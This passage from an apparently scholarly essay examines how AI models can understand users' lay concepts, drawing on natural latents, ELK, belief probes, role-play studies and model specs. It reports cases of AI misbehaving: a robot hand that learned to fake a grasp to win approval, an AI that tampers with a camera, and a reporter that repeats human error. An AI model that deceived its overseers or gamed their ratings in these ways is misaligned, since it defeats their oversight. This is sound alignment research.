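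If *A* is a natural latent, it is a function of *B*. Either *X*₁ or *X*₂ reveals *A*, so *A* is something they have in common, and *B* accounts for everything they have in common. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent variable, because each trivially satisfies mediation. To guarantee that her variable is a function of his in both cases, Alice needs one that she could work out from either *X*₁ or *X*₂, which is the redundancy condition.

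The conditions don't have to hold exactly. In one example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches usually give the same answer. Seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other's answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

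If a lay user's concept is a natural latent, the assistant doesn't have to think in that concept, because it can work the concept out from its own concepts. This may be why asking about the temperature of the room was so useful. Two thermometers in different parts of the room will show roughly the same temperature, whatever the user believes about the furnace. But the theorem about natural latents guarantees only that a translation exists. The user and the assistant still have to find out which of their words refer to which variables.

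A more serious limitation is that Alice and Bob must assign the same probabilities to *X*₁ and *X*₂, while a lay user often predicts worse than an expert. But they need to agree only about these two parts of the world. The valve theorist and the engineer can agree about how closely two thermometers will match, even though they disagree about how fast the room will warm up. The theorem can therefore apply to temperature, although it doesn't cover the flow of heat through an imaginary valve.

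Small disagreements also seem manageable. Wentworth and Lorell show in an appendix that if a condition like mediation holds exactly for one set of probabilities, it holds approximately for any other set close enough to it. So a lay model slightly worse than the expert's should make the translation only slightly worse. But if the user is badly wrong about both parts of the world, the guarantee provides little assurance. Lay concepts are therefore safest to translate when they help people predict things they already predict well.

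Even when the theorem applies, the translation may lose what the person cares about. Suppose a believer and a sceptic share an old house. They agree on how often the floorboards creak at night, how often the hall turns cold, and that these always happen together. The believer thinks they happen because the ghost is unhappy, and the sceptic thinks they happen because the wind is strong. The ghost's mood meets both conditions for a natural latent, since either sign is enough to reveal it and it fully explains why they occur together. It therefore translates perfectly into the strength of the wind.

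An assistant that relied on this translation would try to make the ghost happy by sealing the windows. De Blanc's method would probably lead to the same result, because it also matches states by what they predict. But the believer wants their grandmother to be at peace and may not mind the draughts. The translation preserves what the ghost's mood predicts but not the believer's reason for caring about it.

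*Math for AI safety*, a 2026 introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes natural latents as a first answer to when two equally predictive models must translate into each other. It also mentions Eisenstat's condensation, an approach to explaining how an agent's concepts arise from what it uses to make predictions. Some hopes for alignment by default require that most of the concepts people care about be like temperature. If they are, failures like the wind and the ghost may be rare.

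### Learning from an evaluator who misses things

Another approach is to interpret people's reactions using what they believed at the time. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand. Sometimes the hand was only in front of a ball, but people approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. An AI that learns from this approval alone learns to put its hand in front of balls. If it also knows what people believed, it can learn that they want it to grasp the ball.

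In Lang and Forré's theory, a person evaluates behavior by its features. The person's *ontology*, λ, gives the true strength of every feature in each course of events *s*. The *feature belief function*, ε, gives the strengths that the person believes in after observing *o*. *R* lists how much the person likes or dislikes each feature. The true value of what happened and the person's rating of what they saw are then

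value(*s*) = λ(*s*) · *R*

rating(*o*) = ε(*o*) · *R*

where the dot means multiplying the strength of each feature by how much the person likes it and adding up the results. An assistant that knows ε can work out *R* from the ratings, and then use λ to find the true values.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with an evaluator who reviews blocks of code and cares about four features. The table shows how strong the evaluator believes each feature is in each block, with invented ratings. Block E contains a security vulnerability that the evaluator misses.

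| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose first that the evaluator sees only blocks B to E. An assistant that assumes the evaluator noticed everything can work out from B and D that validity is worth 3 and a syntax error −2. It will then conclude from E, which is valid, has a vulnerability and got a rating of 3, that the evaluator doesn't mind vulnerabilities. An assistant that knows the evaluator missed the vulnerability will not make this mistake. But it can't tell whether, or how much, the evaluator minds vulnerabilities, because the evaluator has never knowingly rated one.

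Block A, where the evaluator does notice a vulnerability, resolves the question. The rating of E shows that validity is worth 3, so A's rating of −2 means that a vulnerability is worth −5. The assistant can then correct the evaluator's rating of E from 3 to −2, recovering the true preference even though one rating rests on a mistake. For this to work in general, the features the evaluator believes in must be varied enough that weighted sums of them can produce every combination that really occurs. Lang and Forré call such a model complete. An evaluator who never notices any vulnerability can't supply that variety, however many blocks they rate.

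The assistant also has to know what the evaluator believes about each block, which is unrealistic if it doesn't even have a list of the features the person uses. Lang and Forré therefore introduce *covering*. One model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other allows. The assistant can then use features of its own, with its own versions of the two functions, λ̂ and ε̂. It covers the person's model if there is a linear translation Ψ, meaning one that expresses each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the assistant's, such that

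Ψ(λ̂(*s*)) = λ(*s*) and Ψ(ε̂(*o*)) = ε(*o*)

for every *s* and *o*. If the person could have any likes and dislikes at all, covering also requires such a translation. If the assistant's model is complete as well as covering, it can infer the person's true values from their ratings without having the person's features.

This is close to a mathematical version of the modeling requirement. The first equation lets the assistant describe in the person's terms what actually happened. The second lets it describe the person's mistakes, but requires a user model written in the assistant's own features. Depression could fit this scheme if its severity is roughly a weighted sum of problems such as poor sleep and low mood. If people call somebody depressed only when several problems occur at once, a weighted sum won't work unless the assistant already has a feature for that combination.

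The drawback of covering is that the assistant's model leaves at least as much ambiguity about the person's values as the person's own model would. It can leave more, because it may draw distinctions that the person doesn't. Lang and Forré give the example of a robot hand and a button on a grid of four squares, where the person doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored or turned around. An assistant that treats mirrored scenes as different can't rule out that the person prefers one to the other, since the person's view of the grid makes some of them look alike.

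If the assistant also knows that the person values mirrored scenes equally, the ambiguity disappears, even though the assistant can still tell the scenes apart. This weakens the remaining argument for sharing concepts, that an assistant needs less evidence if it groups things as its user does. An assistant that knows which differences its user ignores can get the same benefit and keep its finer concepts.

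Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal activity as the assistant's features, and getting the person's beliefs by prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator. They call the second step the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it.

Their theory also assumes that every feature has a true strength in every course of events, even if the person can't judge it. This is reasonable for vulnerabilities and for whether a mathematical proof is correct, but it is not clear what the true strength of "the ghosts are at peace" would be. If it were set to zero everywhere, nothing the assistant did could matter to the person on that count. If the person values honesty only because it pleases the ghosts, honesty would then count for nothing too. This is one of the reactions Demski describes, but the assistant would have chosen it for the person without asking.

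### The human simulator and the direct translator

Even if a good translation exists, training may not produce an AI that uses it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the AI chooses actions that lead to highly rated ones. Some of these actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, or it couldn't forecast the video correctly.

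Christiano and his co-authors want to train a *reporter*, an additional part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They describe two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human concepts. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while people describe the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond's position and picks the description that fits. The *human simulator* uses only the forecast video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

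People can supply reliable answers only when they understand what happened, and in those cases both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies them. The two reporters disagree when the tampering is good enough to fool people, but then people can't supply the right answers.

Better answers for the hard cases would help. Somebody could deliberately tamper with the camera and then report what they did, which other viewers might not have noticed. But a reporter could pass this test by reasoning as well as anyone can with human concepts, and still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody knows. People could also adopt the model that predicts the videos best, but it might contain nothing like a diamond, and then they would no longer know how to answer the question.

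Another possibility is to favor the direct translator because it is simpler. It needs only something like a dictionary, whereas the human simulator needs a model of how people reason. But the dictionary may grow as the predictor becomes more complicated, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Limiting the reporter's computing time has a similar weakness, though Christiano and his co-authors think it more promising. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any that they could imagine failing. Their argument therefore doesn't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator.

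The human simulator is an excellent model of the user, but the AI wrongly uses it to answer questions. An assistant needs to predict what its user believes to understand a request, but it should answer questions from its own knowledge. The modeling requirement allows this, but training that only rewards accurate predictions of what people will say may not produce it. Sharing the user's concepts wouldn't help, because an assistant that watched the same video and reasoned as the user does would also believe that the diamond was safe.

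Christiano and his co-authors limit themselves to straightforward questions about concrete things, such as where the diamond is. If the question is whether a ghost is at peace, the direct translator has nothing to translate, but the human simulator will still give an answer.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, paying out $274,000 including honorable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*. The center gave prizes to proposals that overcame its earlier counterexamples, then described new counterexamples to the main types of proposal.

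One winning idea used the example of a robber who puts up a screen with a false picture of the diamond. The screen goes up faster on each attempt, until the camera can no longer catch it. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the last two attempts, but the human simulator suddenly reports that the diamond is safe. Training could therefore penalize reporters whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's state barely changes. This fails if the predictor represents information in something like sentences, because a small change to a sentence, such as adding "not", can greatly change its meaning.

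Researchers have since found patterns in language models' internal activity that can sometimes reveal whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. Lang and Forré mention this work and note that others interpret the findings differently. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026) proves that even if every evaluation during training is correct, a method that doesn't favor some capable AIs over others can't guarantee an honest one. Methods that do favor some might still work, as might methods that make honesty likely without guaranteeing it. The proof assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't cover the mismatched concepts that make translation hard.

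*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) tries to use what a model has already learned about good evaluation. The researchers train a language model with evaluators of different quality and indicate the evaluator's quality each time. They hope that, once deployed, the model will act as it would for an ideal evaluator. This might favor the direct translator, but only if the model's concept of a better evaluator extends to things that no evaluator in training could see.

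### Temperature, depression and ghosts

A lay concept like room temperature has a direct counterpart in the expert's model, so the assistant already shares it without giving up anything it knows. The assistant then only has to choose whether to share or model the user's beliefs about how to change the temperature, and modeling them is better, as it was for the thermostat request.

Depression splits into several things in the expert's model, and so does being warm, which depends on the walls, draughts and damp clothes as well as the air. An assistant that had only the lay concept would know what the user wanted but might not think of drying their clothes. One that modeled the lay concept could work on each part separately, if it learned how much each part mattered to the user.

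Modeling a user's concept becomes harder when its parts change independently in a way the user has never experienced. Suppose a treatment restores a patient's sleep but leaves them unable to enjoy anything. The patient may have no settled view on whether their depression has improved, because their sleep and mood had always got better or worse together. Sharing the concept wouldn't give the assistant an answer either. But an assistant that knows the parts can see that there is a choice to make and describe it to the patient in terms of sleep and enjoyment.

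Ghosts have no counterpart in the expert's model. An assistant that shared the believer's concept could say whether the ghost was at peace, but the answer would be false or meaningless. An assistant that modeled the concept could predict what the believer would do and what would reassure them, as a fraudulent medium can. To serve the believer well, the assistant would also have to learn how they would want to change their values if they stopped believing in ghosts, which they may not know themselves.

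An assistant can handle many requests about ghosts without settling whether ghosts exist. If a user asks for a reminder to light a candle for their grandmother's ghost on Sunday, the assistant can set one. If the user asks whether the ghost is angry with them, the assistant can say that it knows of no good evidence for ghosts and ask why they are worried. The user may have quarreled with their grandmother shortly before she died, and the assistant can talk with them about the quarrel.

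## Lay and expert concepts inside one language model

An engineer usually has one theory of the thermostat and has to imagine the other. Most current assistants are language models, neural networks trained to predict the next word in huge collections of text. That text includes writing by both engineers and people who hold the valve theory, so the network may not be limited to one theory.

### Text by authors who disagree

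In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that predicting text rewards a model for working out what the author believes. The start of a document is evidence about those beliefs, which help to predict the rest. Suppose an author begins by announcing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people think they are, but to continue the text plausibly, a model needs some idea of what else the author would believe, and has to write from those beliefs whether or not they are true.

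Andreas tested this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, and a third believe a different set, B. The rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 percent fitted an A author, 33 percent fitted a B author, and 36 percent fitted only an author who believes both sets.

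The network had also learned to tell the types of author apart. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, was trained on the network's state at the fifth statement and identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy. That is close to the best possible accuracy if the two sets of statements are the same size and don't overlap. In that case, an author who believes both sets has a one in 16 chance of taking the first five statements from a single set, and will then look like an A or a B author. Authors who believe both sets write a third of the articles, so even the best possible classifier would be wrong about 2 percent of the time.

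Andreas then started the network in the average state it had for A articles, and it produced A statements 89 percent of the time. The network can write from either set of beliefs without holding either. Andreas thinks the same is true of language models trained on text by people who disagree, and that we shouldn't expect such a model to have a single belief about any given statement.

In one of Andreas's examples, a 2022 version of GPT-3 continued a story about Pat, who is watching somebody drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story called Pat a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, then added that this is incorrect and explained why. Even this early model could supply both the lay and the expert prediction in the same passage.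 However, it was writing about Pat, which may be easier than writing from Pat's point of view.

### Probes for what somebody believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for a character's beliefs inside Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They gave the model the story followed by a statement, such as "The pitcher contains almond milk." They trained one set of probes to detect whether the statement was true and another to detect whether Noor would believe it.

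Many parts of the network carried information about the truth. Most parts were no better than chance at showing what Noor believed, but a group in the middle layers showed this with over 80 percent accuracy.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Zhu and colleagues also changed the activity in these parts. They pushed it in the direction their probes associated with a character's false belief. Mistral-7B's accuracy on questions about characters with false beliefs rose from 33 to 66 percent, while its accuracy on characters with true beliefs fell from 95 to 85 percent. Random pushes had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to use this activity when it answers.

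The results for a second model, DeepSeek-7B, are less convincing. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47 to 74 percent, but the share of stories where it got both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 percent. The push may just have made the model more likely to answer that a character hadn't noticed something. That explanation fits Mistral-7B less well, because its share of stories with both versions right rose from 31 to 58 percent.

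Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found that they could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal state of an open chat model, and could change the model's answers by changing that state. This is a coarse sort of user model. Knowing that somebody is well educated doesn't reveal their theory of the thermostat, as Kempton's informant Bill shows.

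Noor's story has a similar limitation. Noor and her coworker disagree about what is in a pitcher, but they have the same concept of milk. A model that tracks both beliefs needs two values for one fact. To track the valve theorist's beliefs, a model needs a second account of how heating works that lets it derive what that user expects in situations no text has described. Probes like these don't show whether a model has such an account.

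### Playing somebody who knows less

A more direct test is to ask the model to play somebody else before giving it a task, as Salewski and colleagues (2023) did in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*. Models playing an expert in a subject did better on questions about it than models playing an expert in a different subject. When models played children of different ages in a simple game of chance, their willingness to explore changed with age much as real children's does. But a lower score doesn't show that a model made the same mistakes a real non-expert would make, since any mistakes would lower it.

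*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether newer models could keep a character's ignorance separate from their own knowledge. In one scene, a character who doesn't know Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. The model understands the Spanish but has to answer as someone who doesn't. Each scene has a second version with a different object and place, so that Zhang could subtract lucky guesses.

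In 11 open-weight models, characters revealed what they could not have understood 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and speech they could not have heard 72 points more often. Yet when Zhang asked the models directly whether the character had understood the Spanish, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87 percent of scenes. Their characters revealed just as much in the scenes where the models had answered correctly. In four of the models, changing a hidden fact also made characters 49 to 63 points more likely to search the place it named.

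These models could report what their character knew, but they still spoke and acted on their own knowledge. So finding a lay belief inside a model, or getting the model to state it, doesn't show that the model will use it when it should. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber found a similar problem in people, using earnings forecasts.

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely leaked, so this failure isn't inevitable. For GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, the rate never exceeded 1 point. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate was 26 points when the scene only listed the languages the character spoke, but 3 points when the model reasoned for longer. Some of the success depended on small details of the input. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on unheard speech rose from 0 to 21 points when Zhang changed the instructions, the character description, the layout and the question together.

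The most reliable remedy was to leave out of the input anything the character couldn't perceive, which reduced the leak to zero in the open-weight models. That works for an overheard sentence but not for the physics of furnaces, which the model learned in training and retains in every conversation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested knowledge of this second kind. They asked models playing people with no knowledge of certain items to rate both the real items and invented ones that looked much the same. The models still rated some real items differently from their invented counterparts, even when told outright that the person knew nothing about them. Without ratings from people who really know nothing about the items, though, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is a mistake.

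### Reasoning from a wrong theory

Students' misconceptions are a harder test, because each one implies specific wrong answers. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, described a misconception to a model and asked which answer a student who held it would choose on a multiple-choice math question. For example, a student who thinks the range of a list of numbers is its largest number would say that the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 17, when the right answer is 27. GPT-4.1 answered 92.4 percent of the questions correctly but chose the student's answer only 66.3 percent of the time.

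Stronger models have since done much better on a similar task. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, used 60 questions about short Python programs, based on 30 misconceptions that teachers know from real students. For example, when a program joins two conditions with "and", Python doesn't check the second if the first is false. Some beginners think Python always checks both, so they expect an error from a condition that is never checked. Claude Opus 5 chose the answer that fitted the stated misconception 96.7 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 95 percent. The two studies used different questions, and another model wrote the Python ones to bring out the misconceptions, so some of the improvement may come from easier questions.

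Models with extra training on code were worse at reproducing misconceptions. Qwen3-coder gave the misconceived answer 45 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for a general model of the same size and family. In its written reasoning, it first assumed the misconception and then switched to solving the problem. Yeltekin attributes this to the large amount of correct code in its training.

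A model can choose the student's answer without reasoning as the student would. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a student's wrong answer, 4, to a problem about plastic spoons. The model worked out the correct answer, 10, and then added a step to reach 4. A tutor who relied on this explanation would correct a mistake the student never made.

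A conversation puts more pressure on the wrong theory than a single question does. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) had seven open models play a student who has just given a wrong answer. Asked for 182 − 125, a student who always takes the smaller digit from the larger gets 63 instead of 57. The model then received one of three kinds of feedback from a teacher. The teacher either explained the actual misconception, explained a different one, or only said that the answer was wrong. A student who really held the misconception should change to the right answer mainly in the first case. Do and colleagues therefore scored each model by

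score = *F*ₜ − (*F*ₘ + *F*ᵍ) / 2

where *F*ₜ is the share of correct answers after feedback on the actual misconception, *F*ₘ the share after feedback on a different one, and *F*ᵍ the share after hearing only that the answer was wrong. These are the results for three of the models on arithmetic problems:

| Model | Actual misconception | Different misconception | Only "wrong" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
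| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14 on any set of problems, and the models best at solving the problems scored lowest. They seem to have treated any correction as a reason to solve the problem properly.

This test was unfair in one respect, because it gave the models the student's wrong answer without the misconception behind it, so they could hardly stick to that misconception. But in a further test, the models first explained how they had reached the wrong answer. Several of the stronger ones gave an explanation that fitted the misconception, then abandoned it as soon as the teacher objected.

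The simulated pupils in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, by Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), were told explicitly what they knew and which mistakes to keep making. Teachers practiced on these pupils, and the researchers collected moments when a pupil showed too much understanding. They then gave several models the question from each of these moments, with and without the conversation that led up to it. On subtraction, GPT-5.3-chat broke its instructions 61.7 percent of the time when it saw only the question, and between 70 and 90 percent of the time when it also had a conversation to continue. On a science lesson, the rate rose from 21.6 percent to between 33 and 47 percent.

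Xu and colleagues chose these moments because a model had already failed there, so the rates don't show how often such pupils slip in an ordinary lesson. More capable models generally slipped less. But GPT-5.5 slipped slightly more in conversation when it reasoned for longer, whereas longer reasoning had helped Claude Sonnet 5.5 keep its character's secrets. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances both to remember its role and to solve the problem.

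Strong models can therefore apply a wrong theory to a single question if someone states it for them, but they are less reliable at keeping to it while a teacher tries to talk them out of it. An assistant rarely needs to keep to a wrong theory under that kind of pressure. To interpret "set it to 30", for example, it only needs to work out once what someone who holds the valve theory would mean.

### Predicting the student from outside

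A language model has to hold back what it knows to play a student, but not to predict what the student will do. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI-II*, built a system on this idea. It describes a student from their earlier work, predicts whether and where they will go wrong on the next question, and only then writes an answer. In one question, someone walks 300 meters at 10 meters a minute and comes back at 15. The whole trip takes 50 minutes, so the average speed is 12. The system predicted that a third-grader would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The real child got the question wrong, but when the same language model played the child, it gave the correct answer every time.

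Jiang and colleagues examined moments in two collections of tutoring conversations when the real student had made a mistake. Models playing the student made no mistake in 82 to 93 percent of these cases. The predicting system reproduced the kind, place and cause of 31.5 percent of the real mistakes in one collection and 56.5 percent in the other, compared with 17.2 and 11 percent for the best role-playing method. But the system also made many mistakes that the students hadn't. Judging from its published scores, only about a quarter of its mistakes in the second collection matched a real one.

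The improvement came from working out the student's mistake explicitly before answering. Writing about the student in the third person was not enough. When the researchers removed the step that predicts the mistake, the simulated students averaged 80 percent on a Brazilian science exam, compared with 38 percent for the full system and 39 percent for real students. Zhang's results also suggest that a change of perspective does little by itself, since models writing a character's line as the author of the scene leaked only about 6 points less than models playing the character.

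This is good evidence for the modeling requirement. Knowing how to calculate average speed helps in predicting where a child will go wrong with it, so here the expert concept improves the model of the lay one. In role-play, however, expertise seems to make the simulation worse. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found that models weaker at math mostly made better simulated students, which is similar to Hinds's finding about human experts. But even those simulations were better at predicting how hard a question was than which mistake students would make. Their most common wrong answer matched the students' most common wrong answer for only 31 to 47 percent of questions, modestly above chance.

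A model can learn about a lay concept from people who hold it or from experts who write about it. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) found that models had some success in predicting students' most common wrong answer, and suggests that they may have learned this from teaching materials that discuss misconceptions. Similarly, an assistant that knows about the valve theory from Kempton's paper learned it along with the correction. Models also learn from people's own mistakes. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), models trained only to predict text, without later training to follow instructions, reproduce many typical human errors, though usually less often than people make them. Both these models and those trained to follow instructions still struggle to "unknow" things when playing someone less educated.

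### Training a model to make mistakes

Developers could try to give a model a lay concept by training it on people's mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, studied how such training affects the model's correct knowledge. They took three small models that could already solve simple equations and trained them on worked solutions containing a particular mistake, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(*x* + 2) becomes 3*x* + 2.

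As the models learned a single misconception from training, they got worse at solving equations correctly, including equations to which the misconception didn't apply. Adding correct solutions to the training, in some cases only one for every four mistaken ones, largely prevented the decline on these other equations, and the models still made the mistake where it applied.

Training on ten misconceptions at once did no such damage. With 100 to 800 examples of each, the models learned to reproduce the mistakes, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93 to 98 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on many kinds of mistake helps a model distinguish wrong reasoning from right. But with 80 examples of each, the models reliably learned only one of the ten.

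The models also needed training examples that showed the steps leading to each wrong answer. When the examples contained only the final wrong answers, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30 percent of the time, however many examples they were trained on. This could make it hard to learn lay theories from ordinary requests. A request such as "Set it to 30" is like a final answer, and users seldom add the reasoning that led to it. Bill's remark about the gas pedal is much more informative, but he made it in answer to an interviewer's question.

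Andreas's encyclopedia may explain why a single misconception was so damaging. If every example contains the same mistake, the model can predict the text just as well by changing how it solves equations in general as by inferring who is writing. Once the examples also include correct solutions or other mistakes, the model has to distinguish the cases to predict them well. Most of the text language models learn from is mixed in this way, which may be how they can learn both the valve theory and how a furnace actually works.

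Training on mixed text doesn't determine which theory a model will use when it acts. In the encyclopedia, the theory used depended on whose article the network seemed to be continuing. Developers train assistants further to give correct and helpful answers, which probably makes the engineer's theory the default, as extra training on correct code seems to have done for Qwen3-coder. The assistant still has to notice that the person asking for 30 degrees may be using the lay theory.

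## What assistants do with requests built on a mistaken concept

A programmer runs a Python program and gets an error because Python can't find a module. The programmer assumes that a package is missing and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. But the package is already on the computer. Python lets people keep separate environments, each with its own packages, and the program is running in the wrong one. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a set of tests of what AI models do when a request rests on a false belief.

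The agent could respond in four ways. It could comply literally and reinstall the package, but the programmer would get the same error again. It could silently reinterpret the request, switch to the right environment and report that the program now works. It could correct the programmer by explaining that the package isn't missing. Or it could ask a question, such as which environment the program should run in. It could combine these, for example by switching environments and explaining why in one sentence.

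Following the request literally is useless here, but it is the right choice when the user knows something the agent doesn't. Silently reinterpreting the request gets the program running, but the programmer will probably make the same mistake again. A correction takes time to read and may be wrong. A question interrupts the programmer, and it doesn't help if it is based on the same mistake, as "Which version should I reinstall?" is.

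### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, so it has organized the Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

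For the programmer, these values support different responses. Faithfulness to intent is a reason to get the program running, whatever the programmer literally asked for. Human agency is a reason to explain environments, since OpenAI describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new version also has a section on how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what somebody intends. This could help an assistant that has seen its user turn a thermostat far up and then down again.

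The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The detailed examples in an earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though not to its current wording. For example, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

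The 2025 version told assistants to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. If the user might have made a mistake, the assistant should usually ask for confirmation before doing anything costly. But the mistakes it mentioned were slips, such as leaving out a "not" or giving contradictory details through a typing error. People recognize a slip as soon as somebody points it out. The valve theorist who asks for 30 degrees hasn't made a slip, and would confirm the number if asked.

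Another example in the 2025 version is closer to the thermostat case. A user says that the Earth is flat. OpenAI recommends that the assistant reply that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere, then ask why the user brought it up. If the user is curious, the assistant explains that a departing ship's hull disappears over the horizon before its masts do. If the user just insists, it drops the subject. OpenAI wanted assistants to assume that people generally value learning and truth, and to mention a problem briefly without trying to persuade anyone.

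The same approach applied to plans. When a user demanded a resignation letter, the recommended response was to remind them that they had been saving for a home and needed a stable income, and then let them decide.

However, OpenAI did not want assistants to correct every false belief. For a user who asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the 2025 version recommended answering that some people believe in her and some don't, and that what matters is the special feeling of finding a surprise in the morning. The user might be a child, or a parent with a child listening. This answer works partly because so little depends on it. An assistant could answer a question about a grandmother's ghost in a similar way when the stakes are also low, but a user about to sell their house to please the ghost needs a franker answer.

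The 2025 version used much the same reasoning about whether to ask as the earlier calculation about the cold room, weighing the harm a wrong guess could do against the nuisance of a question. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer about Rochester, New York, and offer to cover a different Rochester instead. If a user wants old emails deleted, the assistant should first show a list of the newsletters it plans to cancel, and it should offer to archive messages rather than delete them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

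*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document for its model Claude, distinguishes between what people want from the present conversation and the deeper goals behind it, and says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content rewritten. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, Claude should point out others it notices, because the user presumably wants the whole program to work, but it need not fix them. By this standard, if someone asks for a room to be heated to 30 degrees because they want to be comfortable, heating it to 30 degrees is too literal and ordering them a new furnace is too liberal.

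These norms fit the modeling requirement better than the sharing requirement. An assistant that believed the Earth was flat could not give the reply OpenAI recommended to the user who believes it. If it knew only the astronomy, it could tell the user the Earth's shape but would have trouble explaining why the Earth looks flat from the ground, which is what puzzled the user.

OpenAI's 2025 version also differed from Christiano on what counts as misalignment. It listed misunderstanding a task as one way an assistant can end up with a misaligned goal, such as when an assistant asked to clean up a user's desktop deletes all their files. By Christiano's definition, that assistant could still be aligned, because it may have been trying to do what the user wanted.

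Publishing norms also doesn't guarantee that models follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec. These tests cover the Spec in general, so a good overall result wouldn't show that a model handles requests built on a mistaken concept well.

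Mowshowitz complains instead that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers, supported by several reasons at once, and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The thermostat request is harder because the user's words, goal and understanding of the furnace point to different actions.

### Does reinterpreting a request override the user?

Suppose the assistant in the cold room hears "set it to 30", decides that the user wants 21, and sets the dial to 21 without comment. The user gave an instruction about their own home, and the assistant replaced it with its own judgment. That judgment may be wrong, since the user may want 30 to dry wet sheets, and the user can't object to a change they don't know about.

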